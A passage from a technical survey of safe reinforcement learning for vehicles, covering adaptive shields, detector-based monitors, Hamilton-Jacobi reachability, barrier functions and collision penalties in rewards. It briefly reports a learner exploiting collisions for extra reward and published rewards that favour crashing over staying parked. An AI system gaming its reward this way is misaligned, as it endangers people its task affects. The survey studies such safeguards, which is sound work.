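| θ between 0.95 and 1.05, φ at most 0.1 | 4.65 | 18.52 |
| θ = 1 and φ = 0 exactly | 5 | 17.35 |

Developers prove the model safe once, with symbolic bounds, and the shield fills in the current values as it runs. They must also prove that tighter bounds never make the invariant stricter. Otherwise, tightening the bounds could leave the shield with no safe action in a state it had already accepted.

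### How noisy measurements become bounds

At each control step the train may receive a measurement of its acceleration, ω = θu + φ − η, where η is a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two measurements with different commands, u_j > u_i, eliminate φ:

θ = (ω_j − ω_i)/(u_j − u_i) + (η_j − η_i)/(u_j − u_i).

The first term is known, and the second has a known probability distribution. Suppose σ is 0.1 m/s², and the car measures −4.9 m/s² under full braking (u = −5) and 2.05 m/s² when it accelerates (u = 2). The first term is then 6.95/7 ≈ 0.993, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1·√2/7 ≈ 0.020. A normal error exceeds its mean by more than 5.2 standard deviations with a probability of 10⁻⁷. The shield can therefore set θ_max to 0.993 + 0.105 = 1.098, and the probability that this bound is false is at most 10⁻⁷. The same holds for a lower bound of 0.888.

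For φ, the rule uses measurements taken while the train brakes or coasts. Coasting is the most informative, because at u = 0 the acceleration equals φ. One such measurement gives a margin of 5.2σ, or 0.52 m/s² here, and averaging 100 of them gives a margin one-tenth as large.

Every such inference uses part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the developers tolerate. If the budget is 10⁻⁶, the shield can derive ten bounds at a risk of 10⁻⁷ each. After that, the train continues under the existing bounds. A separate inference policy decides when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements. This policy can be a neural network, because a bad choice wastes budget but does not make the shield unsound.

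Two rules prevent this policy from exploiting chance. It can use information about which measurements exist, but not their values, because otherwise it could pick the most favourable ones and derive a false bound. It also must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because the train's state by then may already depend on that measurement.

The resulting theorem bounds the risk over the whole run, which is much stronger than bounding it for each decision. If the train starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, with true initial bounds and a budget of ε, it remains safe for all time with probability at least 1 − ε. If training consists of many episodes with separate budgets, the risks add up. At 10⁻⁷ per episode, the total risk over 4,000 episodes is at most 0.0004.

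The guarantee holds only if the environment is compatible with the specification. This means that the true motion has the assumed form for some values of the unknowns, and that the measurement errors are independent and follow the stated distribution. The shield also needs the train's exact position and speed, because the guarantee allows for noise only in measurements of the unknown quantities. A speed reading that is always 1 m/s too low would break the guarantee, as it would in JSC.

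### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues compared learners with an adaptive shield, a fixed JSC-style shield, and no shield. The fixed shield kept its initial bounds, although its learner could see the improved estimates. The table gives averages over three training runs. No shielded learner crashed, so the crash columns refer only to learners without a shield.

| Case | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive | Return, fixed | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
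|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

In the first case, a train 1,000 m from a station and moving at 30 m/s had to stop within the last 100 m. The slope varied along the track, so the shield needed a bound on its effect at each position. The shield could get this bound in three ways. It could use a worst-case value known in advance, which is always valid. It could reuse an earlier bound, loosened by a fixed amount per metre because the slope's rate of change is limited. It could also average measurements from nearby positions and loosen the result in the same way, which is the only method of the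 three that uses any of the budget.

The choice of inequality mattered as much as the measurements. The sensor errors in this case were uniformly distributed, so the shield needed a general inequality to bound their average. The adaptive shield earned 7.0 with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the known range of the errors, but 5.4 with the cruder Chebyshev inequality, no better than the fixed shield.

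The second case used random tracks and tested whether a train can learn how to use its budget. On irregular tracks with a precise sensor, a hand-written policy that used its measurements at every step scored 9.6, and one that collected them for 20 steps scored 8.5. On smooth tracks with a noisy sensor, the first policy scored 6.4 and the second 8.7. The learned policy scored 9.1 in both settings, slightly below the better hand-written policy in the first setting and slightly above it in the second.

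In the third case, a robot had to find a bridge in the dark. It could see the bridge only from within 5 m and with its lamp on, and using the lamp reduced its reward. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, however, the robot stayed safe but was never certain enough of the bridge's position to cross. Its return of −5.0 is exactly the penalty for waiting through all 50 steps with the lamp off.

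The last case adapts ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. An intruder either followed the system's rules or could do anything within its physical limits, and the two aircraft met after 40 seconds. The shield could receive two independent pieces of evidence that the intruder was cooperative, each wrong with probability 10⁻⁴. One piece was not enough to meet the allowed error probability of 10⁻⁷, but the probability that both were wrong was 10⁻⁸. Once the shield had both, the aircraft could make a gentler manoeuvre. Without a shield, the trained policy failed in 25 of about 250 test encounters.

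A larger budget lets the vehicle take more risks. On the smooth tracks, a budget of 0.1 per episode raised the return from 9.1 to 10.2 but led to 124 crashes in training. The theorem allows this, since training ran for at least 4,000 episodes, which puts the crash rate at about 3 per cent at most, and the budget permitted 10 per cent.

The shield took up less than 15 per cent of training time in every case. It also required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X found 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user can complete the others in under an hour.

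These results are good evidence that a fixed worst-case model can waste much of a vehicle's performance and that measurements can recover most of it. They are weaker evidence about safety in the real world, because the simulations satisfied the shields' assumptions about how the vehicles move. For instance, if a train's brakes fade as they heat up, θ would not be constant, and old measurements would give false confidence.

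### When a camera supplies the state

All these methods need to know where the obstacle is. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, obtained this information from images. Their system, VSRL, has three parts:

1. Before the agent starts to learn, developers train an object detector to locate everything that matters for safety. They create the training images by pasting a picture of each object onto a background in many positions and orientations.
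2. They prove a dL model of the vehicle and derive a controller monitor from it.
3. At each learning step, the detector converts the image into coordinates, and the monitor uses these to check the proposed action. If the monitor forbids the action, VSRL substitutes a permitted one at random.

The detector ignores objects that affect only the reward, but the policy still receives the whole image and can learn to collect them.

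VSRL allows for detection errors by adding a safety margin. In the simplest example, a vehicle moves along a line towards an obstacle, and perception errors are at most ε/2. The proof shows that the distance between the vehicle and the obstacle stays above ε, not just above zero. For the car in the running example, a detector that may overestimate the distance by 1 m would raise the threshold for accelerating from 17.35 to 18.35 m.

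Hunt and colleagues prove that the vehicle remains safe if the detector and the model meet the proof's assumptions. They also prove that, although VSRL replaces forbidden actions, an agent can still learn a policy as good as the best one that chooses only permitted actions.

They tested VSRL in four simulated environments. In XO, the agent collects crosses and avoids circles. In the others, it follows a car, steers to a goal among obstacles, or tidies up scattered objects. The 2020 version of the paper gives these results for VSRL and for PPO without protection:

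| Environment | Reward, PPO | Reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Tidying up | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the tidying task, hitting an obstacle removed it and scattered new objects, which the agent could collect for reward. VSRL prevented the agent from exploiting collisions in this way because the monitor did not depend on the reward. This protection barely reduced performance in these tests, although neither method learned the last two tasks well.

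The scenes were so simple that one picture of each object and one background were enough to train the detector. The agents that moved continuously also had separate sensors for speed and heading. The experiments show that a detector and a symbolic monitor can work together, but they provide little evidence about street scenes with rain, glare or half-hidden pedestrians.

Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can verify that a detector's errors stay within a given bound, and that there is no compelling evidence that such a bound covers all the ways detectors fail. The theorem also requires the sequence of detected positions to fit the model of motion. Suppose the error in the measured distance jumps from +0.3 m to −0.3 m between two images. The detector has stayed within a bound of 0.3 m, but a stationary obstacle appears to have moved 0.6 m. The theorem does not cover this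 unless the model allows for such jumps. VSRL also has no model monitor, so it cannot detect when the motion no longer fits the model.

### Gaps that remain

If the detector misses an obstacle, the monitor cannot check actions against it, and no safety margin can compensate. The 2020 version of the VSRL paper proposes making the detector more robust against deliberately misleading images. This could make misses rarer, but any safety claim about the real vehicle would still depend on how often they occur. Even small errors in front of an obstacle can keep a policy without memory from settling on left or right.

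Other road users can do things that the developers did not foresee. The ACAS X shield treats an uncooperative intruder as an opponent, but assumes that its vertical acceleration is at most 3 m/s². *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that detects when the environment violates the shield's assumptions, revises them and computes a new shield. This is more cautious than JSC's free choice of actions. But the new shield can only help after a violation, and a single unexpected swerve may already have caused a collision by then.

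The proof also assumes that the controller decides again within T seconds. Suppose the car starts accelerating 17.35 m from an obstacle, but a computing delay makes its next decision come after 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5. By then it is travelling at 11.6 m/s with 8.71 m left and needs 13.46 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s. To allow for the delay, developers would have to set T to 0.8 seconds, which raises the threshold from 17.35 to 22.1 m. The type of detector that VSRL uses processes 52 to 142 images per second. Even at the slower rate, a car at 10 m/s travels only 0.19 m per image, so rare long delays matter more than the usual processing time.

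Finally, the vehicle may reach a state with no safe action. JSC's formal definition ends the learning process when the monitors permit no action, while VSRL and the method with several candidates assume that this never happens. Feng and colleagues require a proof that the controller always has a permitted action while the invariant and the bounds hold. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a similar property, non-blocking. If a non-blocking shield permits an action, every outcome the model allows leaves at least one permitted next action.

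These proofs show that the controller will not steer or drive itself into a state where no safe action remains, but they do not apply after an event outside the model. For example, if the detector first notices an obstacle 8 m away, a car travelling at 10 m/s can no longer stop in time. It hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s if it brakes fully and at 10 m/s if it does nothing. Both collisions violate the same safety formula, so developers who want the slower one have to specify it separately, for instance with a rule to brake fully whenever no safe action remains.

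## Can the safe set be computed instead of proved by hand?

A person had to find the condition x + v²/2B ≤ e before KeYmaera X could check the proof about the car. Finding such a condition was easy for a straight road, but it is much harder for a car that turns, skids or shares the road with others. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest invariant safe set directly from a model of the vehicle. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so researchers have looked for methods that need less of it, and most of these give up part of the guarantee.

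### Safety as a game

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, treat safety as a game between the controller and an opponent who chooses the disturbance. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative in a collision. For the car in the running example, it is simply the distance d. The score of a run is the smallest margin that ever occurs in it. The controller wants a high score and the opponent a low one, and the value function V(x) is the score when both play perfectly:

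V(x) = inf over disturbance strategies, sup over controls, of inf over t ≥ 0 of l(x(t)).

The opponent can respond to the controller's current action but not to its future ones. If V(x) ≥ 0, the controller can avoid a collision forever under any disturbance within the assumed bounds.

Without disturbances, the car's best move is to brake fully, and its smallest margin is the distance left when it stops. So while the car approaches the obstacle, V = d − v²/2B. At 10 m/s, V is zero when the obstacle is 10 m away.

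For most vehicles nobody can write down such a formula. A computer then starts from V = l at the end of a time horizon and works backwards by solving the differential inequality

min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0.

The first term keeps V from exceeding the present margin, since the present is part of the run. The second keeps V constant along an optimally played run until the margin reaches its minimum. As the horizon grows, V stops depending on time inside the safe set.

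The car's formula passes this test. The car's distance changes at the rate −v and its speed at the rate a, so ∇V · f = −v − va/B. The best choice, a = −B, makes this zero. The first term is v²/2B, which is never negative, so the smaller of the two terms is zero, as required.

Fisac and colleagues use V to filter the actions of any learning algorithm. The learner chooses its own actions while V > 0, and the optimal safe action replaces its choice when V reaches zero. Intervening only at V = 0 is enough because a continuous motion can leave the safe set only by crossing its edge. At 10 m/s, the learner can take any action when it is 10.5 m from the obstacle, and the filter applies full braking at 10 m.

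That assumes the filter reacts instantly. If the car decides only every half second, accelerating from 10 m/s lowers V by 7.35 m before the next decision. The filter can then allow acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 17.35 m away, the same threshold as in the dL proof.

The computed safe set also depends on the assumed disturbance. If the road may slope enough to take 0.8 m/s² off the braking, the car needs 11.9 m to stop instead of 10 m. If developers allow for only 0.5 m/s², the computed safe set begins 11.1 m from the obstacle, and a car that brakes fully from there on the steeper road would still hit the obstacle at 2.6 m/s.

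Fisac and colleagues reduce this risk with a further theorem. For any α ≥ 0, the set of states with V ≥ α is also invariant, and the assumed bound needs to be correct only on the surface where V = α. Their system estimates the disturbance from flight data and intervenes earlier, at a higher value of V, when measurements indicate that the bound may be wrong. They tested it on a quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The quadrotor never crashed, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. It also backed away when they switched on a fan that it had not encountered before.

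### What a grid costs

The computer normally stores V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a car described by its position in the plane, heading and speed needs 10⁸ cells, or 0.8 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Adding sideways speed and rate of turn, which matter in a skid, raises this to 10¹² cells and 8 terabytes. The computer also has to update every cell at every time step. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous state variables.

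This computation happens before the vehicle sets off. While the vehicle is driving, the filter only looks up a value and its slope, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. However, the map of obstacles must also be known in advance.

### When the vehicle can jump

The argument for intervening only at the edge fails in a hybrid system. Suppose the last 12 m before the obstacle are wet, and the car can brake there at only 3 m/s². When the car reaches the wet patch at 10 m/s, a filter computed for the dry road gives V = 12 − 10 = 2 m, so it does not intervene. On the patch the car needs 16.7 m to stop, so V jumps from 2 to −4.7 m without passing through zero, and even full braking ends in a collision at 5.3 m/s.

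Crossing onto the patch is a forced transition, because the car cannot stay in "dry" mode once it is there. A reset can have the same effect by changing the continuous state, as when a robot's foot hits the ground and its velocity changes instantly. Some modes allow no control, so a jumping robot has to choose a jump that avoids a mid-air collision before it leaves the ground.

Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) handle all three in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* by computing one value function per mode and linking them. In each backward time step, the algorithm first updates every mode as if no switches existed. It then compares staying in the mode with every switch the controller could choose, evaluating each switch at the state after its reset, and keeps the best option. Where the model forces a switch, the algorithm compares only the switches. If the environment rather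 than the controller decides which switch occurs, the algorithm can assume the worst one.

For the wet road, this calculation would show that the car must enter the patch at no more than 8.5 m/s. A car at 10 m/s needs 2.8 m of dry road to slow to that speed, so the edge of its safe set moves from 10 to 14.8 m.

The hybrid filter first checks the learner's proposed switch. If the switch leads to a state with a negative value, the filter substitutes the best available switch, which may be to stay in the same mode. It then checks the continuous action as an ordinary filter would. Borquez and colleagues prove that this keeps the system in the safe set under any learner or other controller. The proof applies to the exact value function, but the algorithm computes an approximation on a grid. No algorithm can determine the exact reachable set for every hybrid system.

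In one simulation, a 1 kg robot had to pass obstacles taller than its legs. One controller pushed it along the ground and another made it hop too low, so without the filter the robot would have hit the first obstacle in both cases. The filter intervened just before take-off to make the robot jump high enough. It intervened earlier at the second obstacle because the robot still had downward speed from its first jump. In another simulation, a spacecraft's thrusters could run for 60 seconds and then needed 300 seconds to cool. The spacecraft's controller did nothing, but the filter fired the thrusters early enough to avoid every obstacle.

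### Reaching the goal as well

A vehicle that stays in the safe set may never arrive. Borquez and colleagues therefore also compute a reach-avoid set, which contains the states from which the vehicle can reach a goal within a given time without hitting anything first. With g(x) negative inside the goal and l(x) now positive inside an obstacle, they give each run the cost

J = min over s of max{ g(x(s)), max over r ≤ s of l(x(r)) }.

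J is negative only if at some moment s the vehicle is in the goal and has touched no obstacle up to then. Computing the safe states and the states that can reach the goal separately, then intersecting the two sets, would not be enough because, as Hsu and colleagues note, a vehicle may be able to stay safe or reach the goal but not both. For example, a car in front of a blocked lane can stay safe by stopping, or reach its goal by driving through the barrier.

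Borquez and colleagues tried the method on a four-legged robot that had to weave between poles, climb a slope, crawl under a bar and cross slippery ground. They reduced the robot to four continuous variables and gave each kind of ground its own mode. The calculation used a grid of 980,000 points and took about seven hours on a laptop processor. A separate controller, either conventional or learned, moved the legs.

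Before the hardware tests, they simulated 100 runs at each of three levels of disturbance and compared the method with three model-predictive controllers. All the planners used the same reduced model. The table gives the percentage of arrivals without a collision.

| Disturbance (m/s) | Reach-avoid set | MPC | MPC with a barrier function | MPC from random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 2 |
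| 0.2 | 99 | 84 | 90 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 81 | 48 | 44 | 15 |

The reach-avoid planner did best under disturbance, at 81 per cent, but its guarantee can lapse because it allowed only for disturbances up to 0.5 m/s. Even a disturbance of 0.4 m/s, combined with the difference between the reduced model and the walking robot, could exceed that bound. The collisions were shallow, averaging 4.8 cm deep on a grid with 10 cm spacing. On the real robot, the planner completed all ten trials without a collision, although people pushed and dragged the robot.

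The fragility in front of an obstacle remains with a reach-avoid set. Where the left and right routes are equally good, the slope of V changes abruptly, and so does the best action. The guarantee covers disturbances to the motion, and Borquez and colleagues have to assume that errors in the estimated state are small enough to be treated as such disturbances. A planner without memory could still waver between the two routes if its position readings were noisy.

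### A safe set learned from test drivers

Four variables are too few for an emergency on a slippery road. A car at 15 m/s with a grip coefficient of 0.3 can brake at about 2.9 m/s² and needs 38 m to stop. If it has less room, it has to steer, and steering too hard makes it spin. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a collision margin and a stability margin in a function h, which is positive if the car overlaps the obstacle or its chassis becomes unstable. The value function depends on six variables: forward and sideways speed, rate of turn, and the obstacle's relative position (two coordinates) and angle.

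Since a grid was out of the question, they trained a neural network on driving data. Five professional test drivers made more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres. Mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million samples, about 35 per cent of them from trajectories that ended in a collision. For a state x followed by x′, the training target for V was

(1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), V(x′)}, with γ = 0.99.

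Here a negative value means safe. The network supplies a cost during reinforcement learning rather than filtering actions. The cost is 0 inside the learned safe set and rises to 1 outside it. The training algorithm maximises the policy's reward while trying to keep the expected discounted sum of costs at or below 1.

In the simulated test, the car had to steer around a stationary obstacle and return to its lane 40 m further on. Jiang and colleagues trained each version with ten random seeds:

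| Cost used in training | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Learned safe set | 100% | 100% |
| Present margin h only | 100% | 70% |
| Learned safe set, simpler adjustment of the penalty | 100% | 90% |

No version collided, so these runs do not show that the learned set prevents collisions. It seems to have helped the car recover after passing the obstacle, but the evidence is weak. If each seed is one run, all three failures would fall in the same group by chance about one time in five.

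They also drove a production car at about 15 m/s on a slippery test track with its stability control switched off. Compared with a conventional planner and tracking controller, the learned policy cut the peak steering angle from 11.3 to 5.0 degrees and the peak rate of turn from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second. The policy transferred to a real car and steered smoothly, but the comparison covers only one scenario.

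### Does any guarantee survive the learning?

Jiang and colleagues prove that repeated updates with their ideal formula converge to a unique value function. The proof requires exact updates in every state, but a network fitted to samples only approximates them. The ideal formula also assumes the worst disturbance at each step, whereas the training target uses the recorded next state. The learned set therefore does not account for disturbances missing from the test drives, such as a patch of ice halfway through a manoeuvre.

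Even with perfect training, the discount factor makes the computed safe set too large. If a car has a constant margin of h = −1 for 50 steps and then inevitably collides, with h = 0.5, the true value is 0.5, which is unsafe. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the formula gives −(1 − 0.99⁵⁰) + 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ −0.09, which counts as safe.

The constraint on the policy is also weak, because it limits only an average. Each step outside the set adds at most 1 to a run's discounted violation total, so a run spent entirely outside totals at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. One run in a hundred could therefore stay outside the set throughout without breaking the constraint. A run that is outside for only 20 steps before it crashes totals at most 18, so about one in 18 could end that way. The method keeps no formal safety guarantee, and nothing checks the policy's actions while the car drives.

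Hsu and colleagues show how to keep more of the guarantee. They learn a reach-avoid value with the equation

V(s) = γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min_u V(s⁺) } } + (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) },

where s⁺ is the next state, l is negative at the target and g is positive in a collision. The last term acts as if the run might end at any moment with probability 1 − γ, in which case only a vehicle already at its target has succeeded. This makes the equation pessimistic, and Hsu and colleagues prove that its exact solution never includes a state from which the task is impossible.

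This guarantee did not hold in practice with neural networks. When a simple car had to reach a circle, the network sometimes predicted success where its own policy failed. These false-success rates were 6.6 and 7.9 per cent for two turning speeds. The rate was 20 per cent for a lunar lander and 23.3 per cent for a game between two cars.

They therefore don't rely on the network alone. Before the vehicle takes an action, a simulator runs the learned policy from the state the action would lead to. If the simulated run reaches the target safely, the vehicle takes the action. Otherwise it follows the learned policy from its current state, which an earlier simulation has already shown to succeed. For the simple car, this reduced the false-success rate to exactly zero. The guarantee now depends on the simulator instead of the network, so the simulator has to be accurate, or at least have a known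 error. That is much easier to check for one car on an empty surface than for a car among other drivers.

### Computing what other drivers might do

For road traffic, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* (Wang and Althoff) recomputes reachable sets while the car drives. The method predicts every position that each other road user could occupy over the next few seconds, not just the most likely one, then finds a trajectory for the car that avoids all of those positions.

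Predictions based on physical limits alone would be too wide to be useful. After two seconds, a car that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction may be up to 16 m from where it would have been at constant speed, which is enough to cross several lanes. Wang and Althoff therefore also assume that drivers obey traffic rules. They assume that drivers stay in permitted lanes, keep to the speed limit and do not reverse, and that those behind the controlled car keep a safe distance. The predicted set contains only positions that satisfy both the physical limits and these rules.

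In each planning cycle, the safety layer takes four steps:

1. It computes the sets that the other road users could occupy.
2. It finds states at the end of the planning horizon from which the car can remain safe indefinitely, mainly by keeping enough distance to brake behind the vehicle ahead.
3. It computes which positions the car itself can reach without entering an occupied set.
4. It looks for the trajectory closest to the learner's proposal that stays within those positions and ends in one of the safe states.

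The layer calculates the required distance as v²/2B − v_a²/2B_a + δv, where v_a and B_a are the speed and maximum braking of the vehicle ahead and δ is the reaction time. If both vehicles travel at 10 m/s, the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², and δ is 0.5 s, the car in the running example needs 10 − 6.25 + 5 = 8.75 m.

If step 4 fails in a later cycle, the car continues on the last verified trajectory. That trajectory ends in a state where the car can remain safe, so the guarantee has no time limit even though each plan is short.

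The guarantee covers legal safety, so it holds only while everyone else obeys traffic rules. When the system detects a violation, it drops the corresponding assumption and predicts a larger set. By then it may be too late to find a safe trajectory, in which case the car needs a separate emergency planner to soften the impact.

Wang and Althoff tested the method on highD, which contains 16.5 hours of drone recordings from German motorways, and report that the safety layer did not impair the learned agent's performance. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) gives figures for an earlier version in which the learner chose only lane changes. With the safety layer, the learner caused no collisions on the test recordings and reached its goal in 85.7 per cent of them. When the layer was removed after training, the same learner collided in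 23 per cent of the recordings. Recorded drivers cannot react to the learner, so these tests are weak evidence of how real traffic would respond to it.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function does not require a prediction of the future at every step. It is a function h(x), now positive in the safe set and zero on its edge, together with a limit on how fast it may fall:

ḣ ≥ −γh, with γ > 0.

The closer the vehicle gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may go no further. The margin h therefore never drops below h(0)e^(−γt), which stays positive.

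For the car, h = d − v²/2B works. Its rate of change is −v − va/B, so the condition limits the acceleration to a ≤ B(γh/v − 1). At 10 m/s, and within the car's own limits, this gives:

| Distance (m) | Highest acceleration, γ = 1 (m/s²) | Highest acceleration, γ = 2 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 17 | −1.5 | 2 |
| 15 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 12 | −4 | −3 |
| 10 | −5 | −5 |

The car slows gradually as it approaches, while the basic Hamilton-Jacobi filter would not override the learner until the car was 10 m away, and would then brake fully. A smaller γ makes the car more cautious.

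If the vehicle's acceleration depends linearly on the controls, several such conditions, for other vehicles, the edges of the road and the grip of the tyres, become a list of linear inequalities Au ≤ b. Wang then solves a quadratic program, which finds the smallest change to the learner's action u_RL that satisfies them all:

minimise ½‖u − u_RL‖² subject to Au ≤ b.

For a car with a single control, the program reduces any acceleration above the safe limit to that limit. If the learner outputs 2 m/s² at 12 m and γ is 2, the car instead brakes at 3 m/s².

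The theory assumes continuous control. Wang allows for decision steps of length Δt by requiring γ ≤ 1/Δt, or γ ≤ 2 for half-second steps, but this treats ḣ as constant during each step. That is slightly wrong in the running example. At 17 m, the table permits accelerating at 2 m/s², but after that step the car has 0.35 m less room than it needs to brake. The dL proof avoids this error because it covers the motion throughout the step.

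Someone also has to find a function for which a permitted action always exists. The controls do not directly affect the rate at which the distance d changes, so the condition has to apply to −v + γd instead of d alone. With γ = 1, a car at 10 m/s that is 10 m from the obstacle would then have to brake at 10 m/s², twice its maximum. A Hamilton-Jacobi value function avoids this problem because it takes the limits of the brakes into account. Wang avoids it by basing the functions on safe distances, and temporarily loosens the constraints when another driver cuts in illegally and leaves the program without a solution.

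Wang trained PPO agents on about 2,100 motorway scenes from highD and tested them on about 900 others and in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other cars react to the agent.

| Agent | Collided, highD | Reached goal, highD | Reached goal, SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.07% | 83.36% | 88.01% |
| Filter | 0% | 93.22% | 68.78% |
| Filter, with a penalty for needing it | 0% | 88.11% | 82.42% |
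| Trained with the filter, tested without | 29.27% | 47.74% | 35.33% |
| Trained with the filter and penalty, tested without | 4.33% | 89.95% | 81.75% |

The filtered agents also caused no accidents during training or in SUMO. Zero collisions in 900 scenes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, so the case for safety rests mainly on the proof. The filter did not reduce performance on the recordings, but it reduced it considerably in reactive traffic. When the filter was removed, an agent that had always trained with it was also far more dangerous than one trained without it. Penalising the agent for each correction largely fixed this problem.

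Wang and Althoff later argued that these barrier functions suit only motorways and short planning horizons, whereas set-based prediction works in any traffic situation. But the barrier method has to solve only one small optimization problem per step.

*Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (Lindemann, Hu and colleagues, 2020) adds a condition for jumps in hybrid systems. Some permitted control must satisfy the usual limit on ḣ during continuous motion, and some permitted control must make h at least zero after a jump. On the road with the wet patch, d − v²/2B, with B for dry brakes, meets the jump condition at 10 m/s because entering the patch changes neither d nor v. It fails the continuous condition on the patch, where even full braking cannot stop h from falling once it reaches zero. A valid function therefore has to use the wet braking figure there. The jump condition then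 rules out entering at 10 m/s, so the function must also require the car to slow down before the patch.

Lindemann and colleagues also learn such functions from recordings of safe behaviour. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they state conditions on the data under which any solution of their learning problem is a valid barrier function. The method needs a known model of the motion. It also needs closely spaced recorded states, because the proof extends the result from each state to a small ball around it. Covering a six-dimensional region with small balls can take as many points as a grid, so the guarantee is practical mainly near a few manoeuvres that have been recorded many times.

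### New places to stall

A quadratic program changes the learner's action as little as possible, and sometimes the smallest safe change is to stop. Take a point vehicle whose velocity the controller sets directly, with its target at (0, 0) and a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0). The policy always drives straight at the target. When the vehicle reaches (3, 0), on the far side of the obstacle, the policy outputs a velocity of (−3, 0). The barrier rules out any movement to the left, and the closest permitted velocity is zero. Moving sideways would also be safe, but its velocity would be further from (−3, 0).

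Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada showed in 2020 that this is a general problem for quadratic programs that combine a barrier function with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that the controller is designed to reduce. The program can create new resting points on the edge of the obstacle. Some of these points are asymptotically stable, even for a linear system with one convex obstacle, so vehicles that start in the region around them get stuck there.

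In the example, how bad this is depends on the obstacle's shape. If the vehicle is a small distance s off the centre line, the component of its velocity along the edge changes s at the rate (D/R − 1)s, where D is the distance to the target and R is the edge's radius of curvature. For the round obstacle, D/R is 3, so the vehicle slides away from the centre line and gets past. A lorry parked across the path has a nearly flat side, so R is much larger than D, and the vehicle slides back to the centre line and stays there.

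The free space is partly responsible, since an obstacle makes any continuous controller without memory stall from at least one starting point. But the flat obstacle traps a whole region of starting points, so the choice of barrier also matters. A round safety zone around the lorry would make the resting point unstable as long as the target is further away than the zone's radius, but the detour would be wider. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada extended the program to avoid stable resting points on the edge of the safe set. Tan and Dimarogonas later modified it differently, which removes unwanted resting points inside the set but only one type on its edge.

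Whether the vehicle stalls also depends on the policy. The policy in the example ignores the obstacle, but a trained policy normally starts to steer around it before the barrier has any effect. A stall is then likely only near the critical points, where a logic variable can determine which side to pass on and the barrier function can keep the vehicle from cutting the corner.

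## How far can the reward alone make a controller safe?

Monitors, filters and barrier functions correct an action after the learner chooses it. Many developers instead penalise collisions in the reward and rely on training alone to produce a policy that avoids them. This requires no model of the vehicle and forbids no manoeuvre in advance. But the collision penalty is then one term in the total reward, and a large enough gain in the other terms can outweigh it.

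### The price of a collision

Suppose a risky overtaking manoeuvre gains 1 unit of reward and causes a collision with probability 0.005. If a collision costs P, the manoeuvre changes the expected return by

1 − 0.005P.

With P = 100 this is +0.5, so the optimal policy overtakes. Only a penalty above 200 deters it.

Discounting raises the required penalty. If the collision comes 100 steps after the decision and γ is 0.99, the penalty is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, so it must exceed about 546. If the developers double the number of decisions per second and keep γ the same, the same delay spans 200 steps and the penalty must exceed about 1,490.

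Published rewards have often been far too lenient about crashes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine of them in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that stays parked. By their calculation, even the strictest of the nine would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.

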